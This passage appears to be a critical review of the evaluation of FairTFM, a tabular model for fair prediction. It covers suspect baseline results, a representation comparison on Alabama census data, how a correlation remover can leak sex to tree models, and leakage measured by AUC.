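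The results on 12 tasks from other datasets, such as Adult and German credit, need more caution. On these tasks, FairTFM has smaller gaps than XGBoost trained under a fairness constraint. But loosening the permitted parity gap from 0.01 to 0.90 barely affected the constrained model, whose gap stayed between 0.062 and 0.072. The constraint evidently did not work on the test data, perhaps because boosted trees can satisfy it on the records they have memorised. The table for these tasks also reports the same equalised odds gap and equal opportunity gap for each version of FairTFM, with the same standard deviations. That is possible only if true positive rates differ between groups at least as much as false positive rates in every task, so an error seems more likely.

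### The Alabama comparison

The developers also tested FairTFM as a source of representations, using the census income task for Alabama with gender, race and age in turn as the sensitive attribute. They trained XGBoost, a random forest and logistic regression on four versions of the records: the raw columns, the output of the correlation remover, the output of the prototype method, and FairTFM's internal features. They tried a range of fairness strengths and averaged the results over three random runs.

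FairTFM's features gave competitive trade-offs with all three classifiers, and with XGBoost they were better than the prototype method's at every point of the trade-off for gender. The correlation remover worked best with logistic regression, but with XGBoost it led to much less fair predictions than the raw data did.

According to its developers, the remover deletes only linear correlation. That would explain a failure to help, but not the harm, which probably comes from the way the remover shifts the columns. In the working hours example, the values for a man and a woman who both work 40 hours a week become 37.35 and 42.65. Anyone who reported whole hours now has a value ending in .35 or .65, depending on sex. A linear model can't use this, but a tree that splits the column finely enough can. The cleaned data may therefore reveal the group better than raw data without the sensitive column,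 and the data owner can't know whether users will choose linear models or trees.

To measure leakage, the developers trained XGBoost to predict each sensitive attribute from each version of the Alabama data. Averaged over the three attributes, the AUC was 0.783 from the raw columns, 0.746 from the control model's features and 0.542 from FairTFM's at λ = 25, where 0.5 is chance. If a higher score from this model always means higher odds of belonging to a group, thresholding the score can produce a parity gap of at most 2 × AUC − 1, which is 0.57 for the raw columns and 0.08 for FairTFM. The AUC for predicting income fell only from 0.834 to 0.805 at λ = 0.7, so the network still kept information useful for that task.

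A determined user might recover more about the attribute from FairTFM's features. The model used to predict it was trained on at most about 1,900 people, because it used only part of the original test set. A larger dataset, or an automated search over many kinds of model, would make the test harder.

The features are also specific to the target task. FairTFM computes them from context records that include the target label, so an owner without income labels could not have produced the Alabama features.

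The developers acknowledge that artificial datasets may not reflect how real sensitive attributes relate to the rest of a person's life. They also acknowledge that FairTFM does not beat specialised methods on every metric, particularly when age is the sensitive attribute. They deliberately used a small network and expect a larger one to give better trade-offs. Some of the best points in their charts come from intermediate stages of training, and picking such a stage would require real validation data for the task.
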